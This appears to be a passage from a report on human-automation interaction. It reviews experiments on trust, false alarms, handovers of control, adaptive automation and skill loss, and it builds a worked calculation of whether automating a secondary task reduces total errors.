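The model also predicts whether the student will let the robot continue. This depends on trust and on engagement in the ball task, which the researchers estimated on a scale of 0 to 10 from how well the student tracked the ball. For hard collections:

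| Trust | Engagement in the ball task | Chance that the student lets the robot continue |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 87% |
| 4 | 8 | 79% |
| 7 | 5 | 67% |
| 4 | 5 | 52% |

A one-point increase in students' engagement in other work has twice the effect of a one-point increase in trust on whether they leave the robot alone. For easy collections, neither makes much difference, and the chance that they leave it alone stays at about 99 per cent. A student absorbed in other work leaves the robot alone, whatever they think of it. However, low engagement may be a sign that the student was already watching the robot, so it's hard to say which came first.

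We can use the researchers' scoring to see when the robot should ask for help. The team got 3 points for a successful collection by the robot, lost 4 for a failure, and got 1 if the robot asked for help and nothing if the student interrupted. If q is the chance that the student lets the robot continue, an attempt at a hard collection is worth on average

q × (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4) = 1.25q

Trying by itself is better for the robot than the certain 1 point from asking only if q is above 0.8. With engagement at 8, the robot should try by itself when trust is 7 and ask when trust is 4. In an easy collection, it should always try. This simple calculation leaves out the points for the ball task and the effect on later trust. The researchers' method included both by planning ahead, and in a second experiment it did better than a baseline policy for most participants.

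A request for help still interrupts the other task, but the robot stood still until the student took over, so the student could finish tracking the ball first. They couldn't safely do that while wondering whether the robot was about to hit something. In most cases, the students tracked slightly better when the robot had asked for help than when it worked alone. Few secondary tasks can be paused this way. A surgical camera can stop until its operator is ready, but a drone has to keep flying while it waits.

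### Information and understanding

Trusting the automation helps with the other task only if the person can safely look away. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, studied this with 30 people in a driving simulator. The car kept its lane and speed, but the driver had to steer around stopped vehicles while earning points by finding a letter Q among Os on a touchscreen. Drivers lost 15 points for coming within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle and 25 for a collision or an emergency stop.

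Everyone drove three times. In one drive the car gave no warnings. In another, a voice announced a stopped vehicle ahead. In the third, the voice added either that no action was needed or that the driver should take control.

| | No message | Warning | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Distance from the stopped vehicle at lane change | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |

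When the car gave instructions, drivers who trusted it more found more letters. In the other two drives, trust made little difference to their scores. This makes sense, because a driver who hears only that there is a vehicle ahead still has to look up to see which lane it is in, however much they trust the car.

Reported trust was also about the same with and without the instruction, but behaviour clearly differed. Drivers who got instructions waited longer and came closer to the stopped vehicle before changing lanes. Petersen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of greater trust, but the drivers may have been waiting for the voice to tell them what to do. Their average distance of 85 metres was not far above the 76 at which they lost points, so their better search scores may have come with a smaller safety margin. The experiment automated the driving, not the letter search, so it is indirect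 evidence about a surgeon, whose automated task supports the manual one.

In a study of trust in a real workplace, Balfe and colleagues observed 21 British railway signallers, all with at least five years' experience of a system that sets train routes automatically. The system doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict it and step in if they expect a bad decision. A researcher sat with each signaller for 90 minutes and recorded their activity every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 48 per cent of the time only monitoring and 9 per cent intervening. Intervention ranged from 1 to 19 per cent, and the differences remained between people who did the same job at the same time of day.

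Signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that they trusted the system, so in this case reported trust did correspond to behaviour. They were also more likely to say they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. Their answers differed from those of the signallers who intervened most on only one of six questions about reliability and competence. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability in workplaces like this one.

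That conclusion goes a little further than the data. All the signallers used the same system and agreed that it worked well under normal conditions, so perceived reliability could explain little of the difference in their behaviour. It might matter a great deal in a workplace where half of the systems were bad. The study also compared only 8 signallers who intervened little with 5 who intervened often. The researchers tested 19 statements against three kinds of behaviour and found nine significant results, where chance alone would produce about three. The study didn't measure errors or delays, so some of the frequent interventions may have been good ones.

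The signallers' answers suggest that experienced people can trust a machine in some situations and not in others. They strongly disagreed that the system coped well with disruption, yet only one of them chose not to use it during the observations. The rest left it on and stepped in where they expected trouble. However, the system helped least when they were busiest.

### False alarms and misses

An automated warning system can sound a false alarm or miss a real problem. Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting when the alarm sounds and "reliance", in a narrower sense than elsewhere, to mean taking silence as a sign that all is well. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) linked false alarms with lower compliance and misses with lower reliance. For example, a pilot who has heard ten false alarms stops hurrying to check the gauges when the alarm sounds, while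 a pilot whose alarm missed a failure starts checking them even when it is silent.

However, false alarms tend to be more noticeable than misses, which might explain the difference. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) therefore made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored drones with an aid that warned of collisions. Trust fell by a similar amount whether the aid was prone to false alarms or to misses. But people with the miss-prone aid complied more with its warnings, and people with the aid prone to false alarms relied more on its silence. A trust questionnaire would not have distinguished the two groups, even though one was ignoring warnings and the other was checking too much.

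Designers usually have to accept more false alarms to get fewer misses, or the reverse. Suppose a surgical system warns when an instrument is about to leave the camera's view, and that an instrument is about to leave at 50 of 1,000 moments.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems flagged | 48 | 35 |
| Real problems missed | 2 | 15 |
| False alarms | 95 | 10 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 34% | 78% |

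The surgeon has good reason to respond slowly to warnings from the sensitive setting, because two in three are false (the figures are invented). A warning from the strict setting deserves attention, but the surgeon also has to watch the edges of the picture.

Safety-critical workplaces nearly always choose a sensitive alarm setting. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, they do this to miss as few critical events as possible, but operators then usually hear so many false alarms that they respond late or not at all. The timing of errors may also affect trust. In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, people steered a simulated farm vehicle by hand with the help of an imperfect collision warning, and they trusted the warning less if its errors had been recent.

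False alarms and misses also interrupt a primary task differently. A false alarm can come halfway through a stitch. Checking for missed problems takes attention too, but the surgeon can finish the stitch first. This is a reason to accept a few more misses than a designer normally would, as long as the surgeon can still spot the problem in time. If an instrument out of view could cut an artery within seconds, it is better to accept the false alarms.

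## Handing control between person and machine

Suppose a drone's autopilot starts to follow the wrong road, and the operator, who has been searching the camera image, has to steer by hand. The operator must notice the need to take over, find out where the drone is and what it is doing, take the controls, and correct the course until the flight is steady. If these four steps take 4, 5, 1 and 3 seconds (invented figures) and the drone flies at 15 metres a second, it covers nearly 200 metres before its flight is steady.

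Each step can go wrong differently. The operator may miss the failure, or may notice it but misjudge the drone's position and steer in the wrong direction. Mode errors occur mostly in the third step. For example, the operator may move the stick while the autopilot is still on, or let go of it because they believe the autopilot has taken over. While steadying the drone, the operator may correct too much or too late.

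Handing control to the machine has the same steps, although they are easier to overlook. The operator has to see that the autopilot would help, check that its settings still fit the situation, turn it on, and watch long enough to confirm it is doing the right thing. The operator can return to the search and recall the suspended goal only after these steps. For example, if the operator has made a detour since entering the route, the autopilot may turn the drone around and fly back to a point it has already passed.

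### Taking turns or acting together

These steps describe traded control, in which either the person or the machine controls a task at a given time. Under shared control, both act at once. In some cars, for example, a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the middle of the lane while the driver steers. A person and a machine can also share a task by dividing it, as when software keeps a surgeon's instruments centred in the camera image and the surgeon sets the zoom.

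Traded control makes each handover a distinct event, which the designer can mark with a sound or a light. At any moment, either the person or the machine is in charge. The drawback is that the person suddenly goes from doing none of the work to doing all of it.

Shared control avoids many of these jumps. A driver whose hands are on the wheel can overrule the motor by pushing harder, and already has some feel for what the car is doing. But the driver and the motor can work against each other. If the driver turns the wheel left with a force of 3 units and the motor turns it right with 2, the wheel responds as if the driver had applied 1, and the driver may think the steering is faulty. The driver can also gradually let the motor do more of the work without deciding to hand over control. Under shared control, a person is more likely to misjudge how much the machine is doing than to be wrong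 about whether it is on, which is the mode error of traded control.

Experiments on who should start a handover, and when, have mostly used traded control.

### Letting the computer make the switch

*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) reports two experiments for NASA that compared several ways of starting a handover. Students had the primary task of keeping the water in two reservoirs between an upper and a lower limit. They also had to reset any of four gauges that rose too high, and click on a bar whenever it turned red. The computer could take over only the gauges. Since the gauges had no effect on the reservoirs, automating them could help students control the water only by freeing their attention.

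Seventeen students took part in the first experiment. In some runs, they decided when to automate the gauges and when to take them back. In other runs, the computer took over the gauges when the student's performance fell too low, and signaled this with a tone and a change in the mode label. Then either the student chose when to take the gauges back or the computer returned them automatically.

| Who made the switch | Screen updates with gauges automated | Gauge problems corrected | Mode errors per automated update |
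|---|---|---|---|
| Student, both ways | 19 | 86% | 1.4% |
| Computer to automation, student back | 53 | 93% | 6.1% |
| Computer, both ways | 30 | 87% | 9.4% |

Students made a mode error when they pressed a gauge key while the computer was controlling the gauges. Multiplying the first and last columns gives roughly three mode errors per run when the computer started the automation, whoever ended it, and about one in every four runs when students did all the switching themselves.

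Students may have lost track more often when the computer switched in both directions because the switches were frequent. Montgomery doubted this, because the computer should also have switched more often when it judged students by the water levels alone, and that didn't raise the rate of mode errors. She preferred the explanation that people are more likely to forget a change they only hear about than one they make themselves.

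These mode errors were harmless because the keys did nothing while the gauges were automated. A more serious mode error would have been to ignore a high gauge in the belief that the computer would reset it, but this would have been recorded as an ordinary missed gauge. Such errors may account for some of the 13 per cent of problems that went uncorrected when the computer switched in both directions.

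Montgomery concluded that the system performed best when the computer started the automation, based on both the water levels and the other two tasks, and the student ended it. This is true of the secondary tasks. With this method, 95 per cent of gauge problems were corrected, and students clicked on the red bars in 1.38 seconds on average, compared with 1.50 when they turned the automation on and off themselves. If the 95 per cent includes gauges that the computer reset, part of that gain is the computer's work. The faster clicking is better evidence that the automation eased the students' workload, because they always did that task by hand.

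However, the water levels were no better when the computer started the automation than under the other methods, and this method earned the fewest points, 1,367 compared with 1,714 when students did the switching. Its score was lower largely because students got no points for gauges that the computer reset. When Montgomery estimated the scores with credit for those gauges, the two methods were almost equal, at 1,869 and 1,872. The gains on the secondary tasks also depended on leaving the automation on for much longer. For someone who cares mainly about the primary task, these results give little reason to prefer having the computer start the automation.

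### Asking the person to switch

Montgomery's second experiment, with 18 students, tested a compromise in which the computer signalled when to switch, in both directions, but the student had to press the key. If the student ignored the signal and performance didn't recover, the mode label changed colour step by step from white to red. Students made no more mode errors than when the computer switched the automation on by itself and they switched it off. This supports the idea that making the switch helps people remember it, but doesn't test it directly, because the experiment had no runs in which the computer switched both ways by itself. A drawback of the compromise was that students used the automation less, and 90 per cent of gauge problems were corrected, compared with 95.

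The same experiment tested how quickly the computer should react. For example, if a reservoir has an upper limit of 75 and successive levels of 74, 76, 74, 77, 78 and 73, a computer that hands over control whenever the level crosses the limit will do so four times. If it waits for two readings in a row on the other side of the limit, it will hand over control once.

Montgomery's patient rule similarly turned the automation on only after performance had stayed poor for two updates. The automation was on for 45 updates rather than 57, and students scored 1,577 points rather than 1,377. They corrected slightly fewer gauge problems but controlled the water better in some conditions. Mode errors fell only when the reservoir task was moderately difficult. Waiting also leaves a struggling person without help for longer, so the right delay depends on how much harm can happen in the meantime.

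### Suggested and forced handovers in the cockpit

The US Army tested a similar choice with 24 of its aviators (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*). Each aviator did four ten-minute runs on the Army laboratory's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. The software estimated workload from the combination of tasks on the screen. It selected a subtask to automate when the estimate was too high and one to return to the aviator when the estimate was too low.

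In two runs, the software only suggested the change by colouring a switch red or green. In the other two, it made the change itself, and the aviator could not refuse or reverse it. One run of each kind also had a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for a change, and let the aviator adjust some of the rules. At unpredictable moments, the researchers froze the simulation, asked questions about it, and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

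| | Suggested | Forced |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation, no panel | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Understanding the situation, with panel | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Knowing the current state, no panel | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Knowing the current state, with panel | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Predicting what comes next, no panel | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Predicting what comes next, with panel | 0.54 | 0.72 |

Aviators scored much higher on understanding of the situation when they made the handovers themselves, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they understood the flight better. One question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous period, which is easier to answer after flipping the switches oneself. On questions about the current state, such as which lights were on, they did slightly worse with suggested handovers, perhaps because considering the suggestions took some attention away from the lights.

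Aviators scored 69 on the communications subtask when handovers were voluntary and 44 when they were forced, averaged over the runs with and without the panel. No other subtask showed a reliable difference. Tuning a radio takes several steps, so a computer that takes over or gives back the task partway through may leave a message half answered, though Vogl and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

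They also conclude that voluntary handovers improved the calibration of trust, because aviators looked less at automated subtasks, especially fuel management, than when handovers were forced. With the panel on, they spent 14 per cent of their looking time on automated fuel management when handovers were voluntary and 33 per cent when they were forced. The trust questionnaire showed no difference. Looking less at the automation doesn't show that aviators trusted it correctly, though, and it was right only about 80 per cent of the time. Aviators in the forced runs also had good reason to watch the fuel, because the computer could hand it back at any moment.

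The conclusion about the panel is harder to accept. Vogl and colleagues say that it raised workload and recommend hiding such information during demanding flight. Their overall workload measure differed reliably between runs with and without the panel, but the aviators' own workload ratings did not. The published averages for the measures behind the difference also seem to favor the panel. With it, aviators monitored the lights slightly better and scored higher for multitasking efficiency. The averages show better predictions with the panel too, whereas the written summary says predictions were better without it. The researchers had reversed some scores so that a higher number meant a higher workload, and a mistake over these scores may explain the contradiction. Until someone resolves it, the experiment is weak evidence for hiding the panel.

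In both the Army and NASA experiments, people kept better track of who was in charge when they made the switch themselves. The experiments measured this differently, one by accidental key presses and the other largely by questions, which makes their agreement somewhat more convincing. But neither supports a rule that the person should start every handover. Perhaps because of the points, students who decided entirely for themselves when to switch kept control of the gauges so long that the gauge task suffered. When there is time, a reasonable default seems to be for the machine to signal and the person to make the switch. When there isn't, as when an aircraft is about to hit a mountain, the machine should act without waiting for permission.

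### Early warnings and late ones

A signal also has to come at the right time. In *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, by Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, the automation was a warning that drew the operator's attention to a problem, so the results concern the first steps of a handover rather than the transfer itself. Students supervised five simulated drones that flew in straight lines towards their targets. They had to steer the drones around dangerous areas that kept appearing in new places, while also searching images for objects.

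For one group of students, a dangerous area flashed as soon as a drone's path crossed it, an average of 41 seconds before the drone would arrive. For the other group, it flashed only when a model predicted, from the student's eye movements and the time remaining, that the student wouldn't deal with the problem in time. These warnings came an average of 27 seconds before the drone would arrive.

Students with early warnings were more likely to look at the problem, turn to something else, and fail to come back in time. They put off a problem about 12 times on average, compared with 5 for those with late warnings, although they usually did come back. With late warnings, a larger share of the errors came from never looking at the problem, but this difference could more easily have been chance. Gartenberg and colleagues describe the errors after early warnings as failures of memory and planning,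 and those after late warnings as failures of perception.

The explanation for the early warnings makes sense, because a student who puts a problem off has to remember it while doing other work. But the eye-tracking data can't distinguish a student who forgot from one who remembered and ran out of time. The comparison is also slightly biased against the late warnings, because they appeared only for problems that the student already seemed likely to neglect. More of these problems would probably go unseen whenever the warning appeared.

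The timing of the warnings did not clearly change the number of accidents either. Drones flew into danger 2.7 times per session with early warnings and 3.8 times with late ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 45 students. The accuracy of the warnings mattered more. In a separate experiment with 22 students, there were 1.9 accidents per session when the warnings marked the right area and 4.0 when they marked a random area.

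A designer might give the operator an early signal to allow planning, and a later one only if the operator hasn't acted. This would reduce the need to remember, but each reminder is another interruption. An early notice that the camera will soon need attention helps a surgeon in the middle of a stitch only if the surgeon can finish the stitch and still remember the notice.

### Automation that comes on when someone struggles

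The same idea can guide an actual transfer of a task. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had 16 people supervise a drone and a ground robot on five-minute missions. Participants identified targets in the drone's image, helped the robot past obstacles, answered radio calls, and reported when a symbol on a map had moved. Halfway through some missions, software took over identifying targets.

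This happened in every mission under static automation, but under adaptive automation only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far. The table shows results for the second half of the mission, except for workload, which participants rated for the whole mission.

| | By hand | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
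| Reported workload, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation clearly helped participants with tasks that the software didn't do. Participants also answered more radio calls correctly, but they did not handle the ground robot any better.

The advantage of adaptive over static automation is puzzling. The software came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point as in the static ones, so nearly everyone got the same help at the same time. Leaving out the people who didn't get it made no difference to the results. Because help was hardly tailored to each person, tailoring can hardly explain why detection was 15 percentage points higher. The cause may have been chance, or some difference between the missions that the researchers didn't intend. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for adapting automation, though it is good evidence that automating one task can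 improve performance on others.

It also provides little evidence about the drawbacks of handovers, because the software kept the task until the mission ended. A system that really adapts would have to give the task back, perhaps several times. In Taylor's robot experiment, the adaptive automation came on three minutes late, which shows how easily such a system can help at the wrong time.

### Getting the task back

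Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested whether regular handovers have a drawback. Twenty-four people without flight training did the tracking, engine-monitoring and fuel-management subtasks of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. In each half-hour block, participants did everything by hand for ten minutes, then had one subtask automated for ten minutes, then did everything by hand again. They repeated this four times over two days. A control group did an unrelated task in the middle ten minutes.

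Performance in the last ten minutes of a block was no worse than in the first ten, whichever subtask the computer handled. Automating one subtask improved performance on the others, but reliably only in the early blocks. Participants got steadily better at doing everything by hand but didn't consistently improve with automation. A short experiment with beginners may therefore overstate how much automation helps people who have done the job for years.

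Participants performed no worse after taking the task back, which is reassuring about ten-minute shifts but can't rule out brief errors just after a handover. If a participant's tracking error doubled for the first five seconds, the ten-minute average would rise by less than one per cent, far too little to detect with groups of six people. When an aircraft is near the ground or a surgical instrument is near an artery, those five seconds could matter more than the rest of the ten minutes. The participants also knew from experience when the task would come back, and they had been mentally counting small irregularities in the automation, which probably helped them stay ready.

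Taking over is harder when the system fails unexpectedly after a person has been passively watching it. Montgomery describes an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995) in which some people did a car navigation task without help, some received recommendations from an expert system, and some watched the system do everything. When the system failed, people who had taken at least some part in the decisions had kept a relatively good awareness of the situation. This fits the idea that people remember what they have worked out better than what they have watched. It also suggests that a designer can reduce the harm by leaving some decisions to the person. Pilots in the task-partitioning experiment responded faster on a monitoring task when targeting was partly rather than fully automated, which is a further reason to consider this.

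Most research on takeovers concerns cars. *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to respond when they have to resume driving. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone or doing something else that required their eyes. They were faster if they got a sound or a vibration rather than only a visual signal or none, and if they had already done a takeover in the same experiment.

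Drivers also responded faster when the situation was more urgent, but this is not a reason for designers to give them less time, because the clock in such studies usually stops when the driver first brakes or steers, which is only the third step of the handover. A driver who wrenches the wheel after one second may have a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror first, but is more likely to hit a car in the next lane. To compare handovers fairly, researchers also have to measure how long the driver takes to reach steady control and what goes wrong in the meantime.

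Surgeons using an automatic camera are still operating by hand and watching the picture, so they will know much of the situation when they take the camera back, unlike a driver who has been reading messages and has to assess everything from scratch. But surgeons also have to take over the camera without abandoning the primary task, which might mean stopping with a needle halfway through tissue.

### Losing the skill

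People can regain awareness of a situation in seconds or minutes, but skill takes longer to lose and to regain, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't measure its loss. An operator who hasn't steered a drone for a year may notice a fault at once, know where the drone is, take the controls correctly, and still crash it while trying to steady it.

The obvious remedy is to return the task to the person now and then. In 1991, Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people were more likely to lose skill with long cycles of automation than with short ones, in which control changes often between person and machine. Briefly returning the task can also help people monitor. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), which Montgomery reviews, people detected more engine faults after the computer had briefly handed the monitoring back to them than when it had kept the task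 throughout.

But each return to manual control also risks a mode error or an unsteady start. Suppose a drone operator needs ten minutes of manual steering a week to stay in practice. One ten-minute session takes two handovers, while ten one-minute sessions take twenty. A single session also lets the operator choose a quiet moment, such as the flight home after a search. If even that is too risky, the operator can practise in a simulator, which maintains steering skill without a handover in flight. Simulator practice would do less to maintain awareness of the current flight, which the operator needs while the autopilot is on.

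## Calculating whether total errors fall

An autopilot that spares a drone operator fifty interruptions an hour can still increase the operator's errors if the operator misses enough of its failures or has to take over often. Whether total errors fall depends on how often interruptions, missed failures and takeovers happen, and how often each leads to an error. We can calculate the answer from even rough estimates of these rates.

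### Person or machine?

One traditional way to divide work between a person and a machine is to give each function to whichever does it better. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, notes a common complaint that the lists of human and machine strengths used for this are too general and contain no numbers. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a numerical criterion for assigning the job of detecting failures. It uses the probability that a failure is present, the probabilities that the person and the machine will each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and the benefits of right decisions and losses from wrong ones.

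If we measure costs relative to a correct decision, these terms combine as follows:

expected cost = p × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × f × (cost of a false alarm)

The probability of a failure is p, the share of failures missed is m, and the share of normal moments that set off a false alarm is f. The person and the machine each have their own m and f, and the task goes to the one with the lower expected loss. In this invented example, a miss counts as 100 units of loss and a false alarm as 1.

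| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Failures missed | 20% | 5% |
| False alarms at normal moments | 1% | 3% |
| Expected cost if 1 check in 1,000 finds a failure present | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| Expected cost if 1 check in 200 does | 0.110 | 0.055 |

The machine misses a quarter as many failures as the person, but it is the worse choice when failures are rare. If only one check in 1,000 contains a real failure, the machine raises about 30 false alarms over those 1,000 checks. The two break even when about one check in 750 contains a failure. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes the same problem in real warning systems, where rare hazards raise the false alarm rate if designers also want few misses.

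*RESCUE* (2026) examines whether a robot should be stopped and reset whenever monitoring software raises an alarm that it seems about to fail. In one test, the software caught 88 per cent of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, when much of the time was already lost. The resets would be worthwhile only if the false alarm rate was no higher than 1.01 per cent. The actual rate was 7.25 per cent, so the resets were not worthwhile even though the software caught most failures.

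The calculation can also favour the machine so strongly that the person's own judgement adds nothing. In an example from *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), an alert tells a control room operator that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Going to look costs 750 shekels if the container is empty, and cleaning it costs 5,040 if it isn't. But after an alert, the chance that it isn't empty is about 0.00003, so the expected cost of cleaning at once is less than one shekel. The operator should obey the alert even when they suspect it is false.

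Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use a similar model to ask when a machine should act without permission. Suppose that the car in front brakes hard and the driver does nothing. If the computer recognises the danger 95 per cent of the time and the driver's inaction 99 per cent of the time, automatic braking prevents an accident in 94 per cent of cases. If the computer only sounds a warning, and drivers respond to 80 per cent of warnings, it prevents an accident in 75 per cent of cases. These percentages are invented. Both systems misjudge safe traffic equally often, but an unnecessary warning is only annoying, while unnecessary braking can get the car hit from behind.

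All these calculations compare ways of doing one task. For a secondary control task this isn't enough, because many of the errors that automation removes or adds occur in the primary task.

### A balance for the secondary task

The rough calculation below adds together the errors per hour in both tasks. It was devised for this report, not taken from a published model, and its inputs are illustrative.

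errors saved = switches removed × extra errors per switch + errors the person would make in the secondary task by hand

errors added = handovers × errors per handover + automation failures × share missed + added checks × errors per check

Automation reduces total errors if it prevents more errors than it adds. Suppose the person would do the secondary task perfectly by hand and automation requires no added checks.

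| | Number per hour | Chance of an error | Errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches removed | 50 | 1% | 0.50 saved |
| Handovers | 4 | 3% | 0.12 added |
| Automation failures | 1 | 30% | 0.30 added |

The net reduction is 0.50 − 0.12 − 0.30 = 0.08 errors an hour, or one error every 12.5 hours of work. With the other inputs unchanged, automation reduces total errors only if there are fewer than (0.50 − 0.12) / 0.30 = 1.27 failures an hour.

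These inputs are only plausible. The 1 per cent for a switch is below the 2 to 4 per cent in the UNRAVEL experiment, which removed the reminders that a real display usually provides. The 30 per cent for missed failures lies between the results for changing and constant reliability in the engine-monitoring experiment. The 3 per cent for a handover is a guess, since the NASA experiments measured mode errors per screen update rather than per handover. In *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression*, five surgeons rated possible errors in a hand operation. They classed a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50 as high and anything above 1 in 50 as very high, so a 3 per cent chance of error at each handover would be very high on their scale.

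### Changing the inputs

The result is sensitive to the example's assumptions. Each row below makes one change to the same example, except the distrust row, which changes both the number of checks and the share of failures missed.

| Change | Saved | Added | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Automation removes only 25 switches | 0.25 | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| Overtrust: the person misses 60% of failures | 0.50 | 0.72 | −0.22 |
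| Distrust: 40 added checks at 1% each, 10% of failures missed | 0.50 | 0.62 | −0.12 |
| A missed failure does five times the harm of a slip | 0.50 | 1.62 | −1.12 |

If an operator trusts the automation too much, perhaps after months without a failure, and misses 38 per cent of failures instead of 30, the benefit disappears.

The 40 checks an operator adds out of distrust prevent 0.20 missed failures an hour but cause 0.40 errors in the primary task. The operator would do better to check less often or at better moments. If waiting until a step is complete lowers the risk of an error from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent per check, the same 40 checks add only 0.16 errors. The net saving then rises to 0.12, which is more than with no added checks.

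The last row of the table matters most for safety. If a missed failure does five times as much harm as an ordinary slip (a weight of five), automation more than triples the total harm, even though it slightly reduces the number of errors. Even a weight of 1.27 would cancel the benefit. With a weight of five, the automation could fail no more than about once every four hours without increasing total harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a general model of expected loss, in which the best level of automation falls as failures become more likely or more harmful.

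But the example is biased against automation, because it assumes that the person never makes a mistake in the secondary task. Someone who steers a drone by hand can also fly it into a hill. Suppose the person would make one such error every four hours, and each would be as serious as a missed failure. Manual control then causes 0.50 + 0.25 × 5 = 1.75 units of harm an hour, compared with 1.62 for automation, so automation is slightly better again. Any extra weight given to the machine's worst failures must also be given to the person's.

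The inputs also affect one another. Each failure that the operator catches usually requires two handovers, one to take control and one to give it back. If these are in addition to the four already counted, they add about 0.04 errors per failure, and the break-even failure rate drops from 1.27 to 1.11 an hour. The extra handovers roughly halve the net saving in the example. Effects that the balance leaves out can be even larger.

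### What the balance leaves out

The balance is calculated for an average hour, but automation often fails when the operator is busiest. Suppose that the operator misses 20 per cent of failures during 50 quiet minutes of an hour and 80 per cent during the other 10, which are busy. If failures are spread evenly over the hour, the operator misses 30 per cent of them, as in the example. If half of the failures fall in the busy ten minutes, the operator misses 50 per cent, the errors added rise to 0.62, and automation no longer reduces total errors.

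We can expect such clusters because conditions that are hard for the machine are often hard for the person too. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) examines 37 accidents, including the 1994 crash of an ATR-72 near Chicago. As ice built up on the wings, the autopilot countered the aircraft's tendency to turn right, without the crew knowing. When it reached the limit of what it could correct, it switched itself off as designed, and the aircraft rolled sharply. The crew suddenly had to fly an aircraft that was much harder to control than when they had engaged the autopilot.

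Automation can also require work at bad times. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, use the term "clumsy automation" for systems that make easy periods easier and hard periods harder. For example, a flight management system relieves pilots in level flight, when they have little to do, but needs programming as they prepare to land. An average of the switches it removes would not show this, because a switch removed in a quiet period prevents fewer errors than a switch added during an approach causes.

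The computer's errors and the driver's can also be related. Inagaki and Sheridan multiply the chances that each reads the traffic correctly, which is valid only if the two fail independently. Suppose that a computer misses 5 per cent of dangers and a driver misses 10 per cent. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same danger 0.5 per cent of the time. If fog obscures the view of both, that figure could be as high as 5 per cent. Two errors together may also do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a fault-detection experiment by Müller and colleagues in which an AI sometimes missed a fault and highlighted a sound area at the same time. This combination did more harm than a miss and a false alarm added together.

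Designers can't choose the best settings for a machine by testing it alone. Sorkin and Woods, in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person and an automatic monitor watching partly related signals. The alarm threshold that worked best for the monitor by itself did not work best for the pair, because people change how they monitor in response to the alarms.

The largest benefit of automation that the balance leaves out is the attention it frees for the primary task. The balance counts errors caused by switching between tasks, but not those caused by having too little attention left between switches. In the drone experiment with hidden bunkers, the autopilot helped partly by freeing attention for the search. In the overtrust example above, the freed attention would have to prevent 0.22 errors an hour to make automation worthwhile again, which is possible if the manual task is demanding.

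If people lose skill after a task is automated, they make more errors, but the increase is too slow to show up in an hourly calculation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) discusses a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. After clinics introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, a type of growth in the bowel, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so the doctors may have lost skill, made less effort or seen different patients.

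Gan and Gan also modelled an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. With their least informative checking software, the organisation detects 86.8 per cent of errors while the software works and 75 per cent when it first fails. With the most informative software, the figures are 99.3 and 21.5 per cent, because the organisation no longer finds routine practice worth its cost. The numbers come from a model, but the reasoning is convincing. Better software makes human skill less useful while the software works, so an organisation that minimises its average losses will let that skill decline.

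An organisation that can't accept this could instead set a minimum, such as detecting at least half of all errors whenever the automation is down. It would have to maintain people's detection skill before the automation fails. If new training takes four months to have an effect and people lose a tenth of their skill each month, they have to start with 37 per cent more skill than the minimum.

### What a trial can measure

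Measuring the inputs to the calculation separately is more practical than counting all errors with and without the automation. When the expected difference is 0.08 errors an hour, a trial that counts all errors would need about 1,100 hours of work under each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, even if no other errors occurred.

A designer can count switches, handovers and known automation failures from the system's logs, and estimate the number of checks with an eye tracker. The designer can then find the extra errors per switch by comparing the error rate on the first step after a switch with the rate on later steps, as in the UNRAVEL experiments. The same method works for handovers and checks.

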